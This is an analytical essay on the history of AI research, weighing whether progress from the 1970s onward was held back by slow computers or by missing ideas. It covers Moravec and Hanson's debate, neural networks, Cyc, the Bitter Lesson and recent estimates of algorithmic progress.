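Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, estimated that the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. As prices fell, researchers bought cheaper computers, and more of them. By his account, they used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade.

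The first of these prices is doubtful as a typical figure. The PDP-6, which AI laboratories were using in the mid-1960s, had a $120,000 processor, and Moravec himself put the price of a new KA-10 system at about half a million dollars. The later part of his account is more convincing:

| Computer | Speed | Price | Price per million operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-10 with KI-10 processor, 1975 | 0.72 MIPS | $970,000 | $1,350,000 |
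| Cray-1 supercomputer, 1977 | Up to 160 million arithmetic operations a second | $8,860,000 | $55,000 |
| Sun-3/160 workstation, mid-1980s | 2 MIPS | About $30,000 | $15,000 |

The PDP-10 is the one that served Stanford's medical projects, and its price was near the top of the $500,000 to $1 million range given in Living Computers' *DEC PDP 10 KI 10 (DECsystem 10)*. The Cray's speed comes from the Computer History Museum's *Cray-1A*. That figure is for applying the same operation to long lists of numbers, which suits image filtering much better than Lisp. The workstation's speed comes from Sun Microsystems' *Sun Price List* (1988), and the measurements in *Summary of Benchmark Results* agree. The workstation's price is a round figure. Moravec remembered tens of thousands of dollars, while the University of York's *Sun 360* gives £8,000 to £16,000 for a typical Sun.

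From the PDP-10 to the Sun, the price of a machine fell about thirtyfold, but its speed less than tripled. Speeds began to rise faster a little before 1990. The Dow Jones News Service's *Sun Microsystems Introduces Sun-4 Series Of Workstations* (1987) reported new models that ran at 10 MIPS.

Individual researchers gained more computing power than these speeds suggest. Moravec estimated that time-sharing left each user of a PDP-10 with about a tenth of its power, so at a busy hour someone with his own Sun had nearly 30 times as much as someone sharing a PDP-10. He could also run a program for days without annoying anyone.

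Atmospheric scientists, by contrast, chose to buy a faster computer. By 1975 the one at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) was so overloaded that its users found the waiting times intolerable. The centre asked for bids on a replacement, and NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3* records that a Cray-1 arrived in July 1977. Researchers on Stanford's medical AI projects had much the same complaint in 1975, but they wanted only to double their throughput. Atmospheric scientists already had equations for the motion of air and could solve them in finer detail on a faster computer, whereas few AI researchers could promise a sponsor such a definite benefit.

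During the freeze, AI programs received very little of the speed that computers gained. Their sparse results in that period are therefore weak evidence that more speed would have been futile.

### Hanson's question about pooling

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, claimed that AI improves at the pace at which its researchers get faster hardware. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, replied in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that if speed mattered so much, AI researchers could have shared a few very fast computers. He asked whose hardware Moravec meant. If Moravec meant the typical researcher's, a sponsor could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest. If he meant the fastest machine available to anyone in AI, he needed to show that its speed had also stood still.

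Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money. He said that the few millions spent on it over decades, even if pooled, would not have bought a serious supercomputer. That is too pessimistic, since nine systems like the one at Stanford cost about as much as a Cray, though a Cray would also have been expensive to run. McCarthy and others believed that they did not need more power, but Moravec considered this a minor reason. He added that the supercomputers used for chess were only being tested before their makers shipped them to weapons laboratories.

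He also described trying to use a Connection Machine, the parallel computer that Hillis had designed. In 1992 he tried about half a dozen ways of adapting a robot mapping program to a model with 4,096 processors. The processors took so long to exchange data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, about twice the speed of his 20-MIPS desktop workstation. Moravec's 1976 network was supposed to avoid such delays, but his experience shows that it was optimistic to count a thousand small processors as a thousand times the power of one.

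He calculated that pooling, by taking the computers from 99 percent of AI sites and giving them to the rest, would have made each remaining site 100 times as powerful. He called this "about a seven year advantage", but thought the political consequences would have cut funding by 90 percent. Seven years is right if computing power per dollar doubles every year, as it did in the late 1990s. At the rate he had used in 1976, the advantage would have been ten years.

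Hanson pointed out that with a tenth of the money and a hundredth of the researchers, each remaining researcher would have had ten times as much computing as before. He asked whether Moravec would endorse such a plan.

Moravec answered with a simple model. A researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Computing power per dollar doubles every year, and a sponsor can fire researchers to buy faster machines for the others:

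| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year in which the hardware is fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | 20 |
| 500 | 2 workstations | 19 |
| 125 | 8 workstations | 17 |
| 10 | 100 workstations | 14 |

Moravec's calculation leaves out the salaries saved by firing people. If the sponsor spent that money on computers too, the ten remaining researchers would each have the power of almost 200 workstations and would reach the target about a year sooner.

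He did not recommend firing anyone. He thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in 14 years, because many advances depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model needed to include how many trials success would take, and how the number of trials depended on both researchers and machines. He added that unless hiring many people at once had some disadvantage, the best plan would be to stop research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

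Moravec reasonably defends spreading money around, but in doing so he concedes much of the priority claim. If progress needs many people trying different things, a sponsor can spend too much on processors. Neither man knew the right balance, and nobody had measured it in the 1970s.

Hanson had also asked why speed should matter in every field. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought these subjects needed too much computing, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. This reply does not explain how a faster machine would have obtained the knowledge.

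### What researchers could have run

Suppose that in the mid-1980s a sponsor had given every AI laboratory a computer a thousand times as fast as its own. The benefit would have depended on the method:

| Method | What a thousandfold speed-up would have allowed | What would still have been missing |
|---|---|---|
| Expert system with a few hundred rules | The same answers, sooner | More rules |
| Blind search for proofs, 10 options a step | Proofs 3 steps longer | A way to choose promising steps |
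| Chess search | 2 to 4 more half-moves | Long-term plans |
| Stanford Cart's vision program | Driving at walking pace, and far more test runs | A way to see blank walls |
| Neural network trained by backpropagation | Larger networks and many more experiments | Training examples |

The range for chess depends on how the program searches. With 35 legal moves at each turn, a complete search gains two half-moves. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique, skips moves once a reply has shown them to be worse than another choice. At best, it reduces the effective number of options at each turn to about six, which raises the gain to nearly four half-moves.

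Neural networks eventually offered the most general way to use more computing, but in the 1970s they had a poor reputation. A perceptron, the simplest kind, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that such networks cannot make certain simple distinctions unless some of their parts receive a very large share of the input.

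The smallest example is a perceptron that should output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. It must output "no" when both are off, so the threshold cannot be below zero. Each weight must exceed the threshold, because either input alone should produce a "yes". But then the sum of the weights also exceeds the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are on. No amount of training can fix this, so the futility claim is mathematically true for this network and this task.

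An extra layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit turns on when the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert suspected that nobody would find a good way to train such networks, but they had not proved it. Many researchers still took the book as a reason to work on something else, and few were looking for a training method that could have used faster machines.

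Paul Werbos had already described backpropagation, a method for training multilayer neural networks, in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, but hardly anyone in AI noticed. It became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. The network computes an answer, and the program measures the error. The program then works backwards from the output, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The units have to respond smoothly, because a sudden threshold gives no indication of which way to adjust the weights.

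The computation for each training example grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a single training step involves no combinatorial explosion. But nobody knew how many steps a large problem would need. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert objected that success on small problems did not show the method would work on large ones.

One of the 1986 networks learned to tell whether a row of six ones and zeros was symmetrical. It had two units between its inputs and its output, and it needed 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows. If each row took 1,000 instructions, a 1-MIPS computer could have finished the training in about a minute and a half. Slow hardware therefore did not prevent anyone from demonstrating backpropagation in the 1970s. This supports McCarthy's view that researchers lacked ideas.

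Useful networks took much longer to train. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. It had 9,760 adjustable values, and training it on 7,291 digits took three days on a Sun-4 workstation. It then misread about 5 percent of new digits. The Sun ran at 10 MIPS and a KA-10 at 0.38, so the same training would have taken a KA-10 about 79 days, if nobody else used it. A determined laboratory might have managed this once, but LeCun's group had to compare many designs. A computer a thousand times as fast as the Sun would have trained each design in about four minutes.

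The digit reader is good evidence against the futility claim as a general rule, and modest evidence that small computers were enough for one narrow kind of perception. But it would have been hard to predict in 1976. Even Moravec did not rely on neural networks. He wrote in a 1998 reply to Anders Sandberg, another commentator on his paper, that more specialised ways of controlling robots and making them learn seemed much better, because a robot's fast processors did not have to work like the brain's slow components.

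### The shortage of data

Someone also has to collect the examples that a network learns from. In the 1970s most text existed only on paper, few computers had cameras or microphones, and storage was expensive. The Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English that researchers digitized in the 1960s, contained about a million words. Even for LeCun's 7,291 digits, people had to find them on envelopes and label them.

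A faster processor would not have solved this. At six bits per pixel, a million-pixel picture contains 6 million bits, and the disk channel on Stanford's KA-10 carried 6.4 million bits a second. Reading a thousand such pictures would have taken about 16 minutes, and a million about 11 days. A training program has to go through its examples many times, so a processor a million times as fast would have spent nearly all its time waiting for the disk.

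Some methods could produce their own data. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he began in the 1950s, improved by playing against itself, and a faster computer could have played more games. Self-play works when a program can simulate the task exactly and determine who has won. Nobody could write such a program for conversation or for walking across a room.

The shortage of examples was partly a choice, since a laboratory that expected learning programs to succeed could have begun recording speech or photographing objects in 1976. But it would have gained little from the expense until disks and memory became cheaper. Speed, storage and examples had to grow together, so a sponsor who bought only fast processors would have left most of their power unused.

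## What results since 1990 say about the two approaches

After 1990 both sides of the dispute got much of what they had wanted. Lenat and his colleagues spent decades writing down common sense, and computers became more than a million times as fast as a PDP-10. The results show whose predictions came true, but since nobody had them in 1975, they don't show what it was reasonable to believe then.

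### Cyc

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, hoping to fix the brittleness of expert systems. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) illustrated the problem with a medical rule that if a doctor asks whether a patient has a symptom and the patient says yes, the patient has it. The rule fails when the patient lies or misunderstands, but an ordinary expert system contains no information about either.

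Lenat wanted Cyc to work out such exceptions by itself. Whoever typed in the rule also had to enter the fact that an interview question is a kind of query. Cyc's database already classed queries as communication. It also recorded that communication requires both people to understand each other, want to communicate, and have accurate memories. By negating each requirement, Cyc could list ways the rule might fail.

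Lenat and colleagues planned to translate about 400 encyclopedia articles, one of each type, into Cyc's language, along with the common sense a reader needs to understand them. For example, "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened" assumes that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. Between 10 and 50 less experienced people would then add about 30,000 more articles, mostly by copying the entry for a similar subject and editing it. At a paragraph a day, this would take about 150 person-years. Lenat and colleagues thought parallel computers were "not a panacea", and would turn to them only if Cyc ran too slowly and better heuristics did not help.

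Lenat reported in a second paper called *CYC* that Cyc had about a million handwritten statements by 1995. For example, people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Liu gives the project's eventual size in *Cyc*, a 2025 retrospective that draws on papers, talks and news reports.

| | Plan of 1985 | Lenat and Feigenbaum's estimate of 1987 | Reached by 1995 | Eventual total |
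|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 30,000 articles | Just under 1 million | About 1 million | About 30 million |
| Person-years | 150 | 200 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Cost | | $50 million | | $200 million |

Cyc reached a million entries with about half the work that Lenat and Feigenbaum had planned for, but they had overestimated what a program could do with a million pieces of common sense. Around 1990, Lenat expected that within five years Cyc would know enough to learn mainly by reading. By Liu's account, Lenat postponed the date several times, and Cyc never reached that stage.

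In 2016 Lenat considered the general part of Cyc more or less finished, and a new company began to sell it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) described a planned personal assistant and a project to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Liu found that all the known commercial uses relied on standard expert-system and database methods, and that nobody had tested Cyc on a public benchmark. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, was secretive, so it may have had successes that outsiders never saw. But a program with general common sense would have been very valuable, so its owners had a strong incentive to demonstrate it.

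Cyc is strong evidence that 30 million handwritten statements are not enough to make a program learn by itself, but slow computers may have contributed to its failure. Cyc's general method of reasoning was too slow, as Hillis had predicted for large stores of facts, and its builders eventually added more than a thousand specialised methods.

Lenat defended explicit knowledge until he died in August 2023. In a paper published that summer, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, could not be trusted to reason correctly, whereas Cyc could show every step behind an answer. He hoped to combine the two, as Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* also reported. Cyc would check a language model's answers, and the model would suggest new entries for Cyc. In 1985 he had planned a much larger role for Cyc, expecting other AI programs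 to use it as their foundation.

### Robots, photographs and text

Robots got faster computers in the 1990s. In 1998 Moravec listed what vision programs could do in real time at various computing speeds. They could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, a complicated grey patch with 10 MIPS, as early self-driving vans did, and roads that changed in unpredictable ways with 100 MIPS. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a rough three-dimensional view of the surroundings.

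Moravec noticed that extra speed also changed how people wrote programs. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text on 10 MIPS computers used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. On computers above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. He thought this was because a faster program can weigh more possibilities, and so has more settings than a programmer can adjust by hand.

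Methods improved during those years too, and Moravec's list cannot separate their effect from that of faster computers. DARPA's races for driverless vehicles give better evidence on this point. In March 2004 the best vehicle covered just over 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Computers had perhaps doubled in speed in those 19 months, so most of the improvement must have come from better software, sensors and preparation.

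The best single case for speed dates from 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto trained a neural network to name the objects in photographs. It was the same kind of network as LeCun's digit reader but about 6,000 times as large, with 60 million adjustable values, and it learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its error rate in that year's main competition was 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the best rival. Krizhevsky and his colleagues had some new ideas, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training to stop it from memorising the photographs. But they also had two graphics processors with a combined peak speed of about 3 trillion operations a second, or three million times the speed of a 1-MIPS computer.

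Moravec's factor of a million therefore gives roughly the computing speed at which learned vision overtook hand-designed vision. The match is partly luck, because Moravec estimated the speed a machine would need to see, while the Toronto group needed its speed to train a system.

Learning from text took far more computing than Moravec called for. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next piece of a word in a huge collection of writing. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A machine a million times as fast as a 1-MIPS computer would need about three million years to perform 10^26 operations.

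Running a finished model takes much less computation than training it. A small model with 7 billion adjustable values needs about 14 billion operations to produce each piece of a word. Moravec's machine could have produced about 70 pieces a second, given enough memory, while a 1-MIPS computer would have needed almost four hours to produce one.

By late 2026, companies were using language models to write software and solve scientific problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for the evaluation group METR that the abilities most useful in AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR estimated that AI had caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put the share below half, because Anthropic had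 probably also given its researchers more computing power.

### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

Many people conclude from this history that the approach that relied on computing power won. The best-known statement of that view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error. Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, which helps until computers get cheaper and a more general method based on search or learning does better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

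Chess fits this pattern well, but the speech project of the 1970s does not. In that project, Harpy beat Hearsay-II with less computation, and people had supplied most of Harpy's knowledge. Sutton wrote that statistical methods, which did much more computation, had beaten methods based on human knowledge. His account is wrong about the project but right about the following decades, when systems trained on recordings took over.

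Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the networks that recognised photographs still contained human knowledge, because their designers had built in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. He also objected that learning everything from data takes enormous numbers of examples and a lot of energy, and that chips were no longer improving as fast as before.

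Brooks was right that people still supplied ideas, but building in one fact about pictures is very different from writing 30 million statements. Even that fact later proved partly unnecessary. In 2020, researchers at Google tested a network with much less built-in knowledge about pictures. It did worse than the older design when trained on about a million photographs, but better when trained on 300 million.

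### Better methods or more computing?

Researchers have since tried to measure how much of the progress came from better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 test scores for 179 models and gave each model a single number for its capability, C. They assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the method. To find k, they compared larger and smaller models that the company Meta had trained in the same way. They could then calculate b for other models and see how fast it rose.

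Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.3 a year, and k was about 0.17. The computing needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The leading models' capability rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so better methods accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement. But the factor of 6 depends heavily on k. Two generations of Meta's models gave factors of 4 and 5, while a third gave 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50. The share of the improvement due to better methods could be from a fifth to nine tenths.

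This at first seems to support McCarthy's view that the field lacked ideas. If the sixfold annual saving continued for 16 years and applied to programs of every size, a 1-MIPS computer could do the arithmetic for a training run that now takes 10^26 operations in about a year. McCarthy would then have been right that the computers of his day were fast enough, although they would still have had far too little memory.

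Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods save the same proportion of computing at every scale, but they lacked the data to check. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with small language models. They removed recent techniques one at a time and measured how much more computing the models needed. Most techniques reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. An earlier study had estimated that methods improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

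In 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design that most language models now use. Unlike the other changes, it saved proportionally more computing when the target was harder. The design it replaced needed 8 times as much computing to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the much larger training runs of 2023. They calculated that the Transformer and a better balance between network size and amount of training text made up 88 percent of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale. That is a long extrapolation, since their largest network had only 29 million adjustable values.

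If they are right, someone could have invented the Transformer in 1975 without ever finding out that it was a good idea. Their comparison of the two designs starts at about 10^16 operations, which would take a 1-MIPS computer more than 300 years. Moravec's machine could have performed them in less than three hours, if someone had collected the text. McCarthy was right that the field lacked an important idea, but a researcher with a PDP-10 could not have recognised it by experiment.

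Kaplan's article is better evidence for McCarthy's side. He wrote that better methods had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing Anthropic's models took to train. If Ho and colleagues relied on similar overestimates for recent models, they gave better methods too little credit. Kaplan's claim rests on Anthropic's own records, and he gave an upper limit for most models instead of a figure for each. Scale may matter less for his claim than it did for Gundlach and colleagues. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guessed that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and the size of training runs changes little over such short periods.

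But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better methods. Tadepalli used a formula for this in which the rate of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45.

Ten times as much computing makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and ten times as much labour makes it 3.5 times as fast. A sponsor with a fixed budget would do best to spend 45 percent of it on computing. Hanson had asked Moravec to supply this kind of relationship. These figures are rough guesses about laboratories in 2026, and nobody knows what they would have been in 1975.

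### What became of the knowledge principle

Language models arguably also support the idea that competence depends on knowledge. A modern language model correctly interprets Goldstein and Papert's sentence about the tickled girl, which it could not do without knowing what people use for tickling. It learned this from text, so nobody had to write a frame for "tickle".

On this view, Feigenbaum and Lenat were right that a program needs a lot of knowledge but wrong about how it would get it. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, wholeheartedly agreed with Lenat that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, but treated how to encode it as a separate question. Lenat and colleagues had not separated the two in 1985, when they wrote that someone must encode the world's knowledge by hand and that "there is no way to finesse this". They also thought that machine learning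 could not succeed on a large scale until a program already had a large store of real-world knowledge, but language models learn without one, starting from random parameter values.

This reading fits recent progress less well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models began to improve almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and learn to do so largely by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. They improved mostly because they got better at using the knowledge they had, and they use more computing for each answer.

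Lenat and Feigenbaum could have replied that a good way of working through a problem is itself knowledge, because they had counted methods and heuristics as knowledge from the start. But if everything a program learns counts as knowledge, no result could disprove their principle, and it is no longer a reason to hire knowledge engineers instead of buying faster computers.
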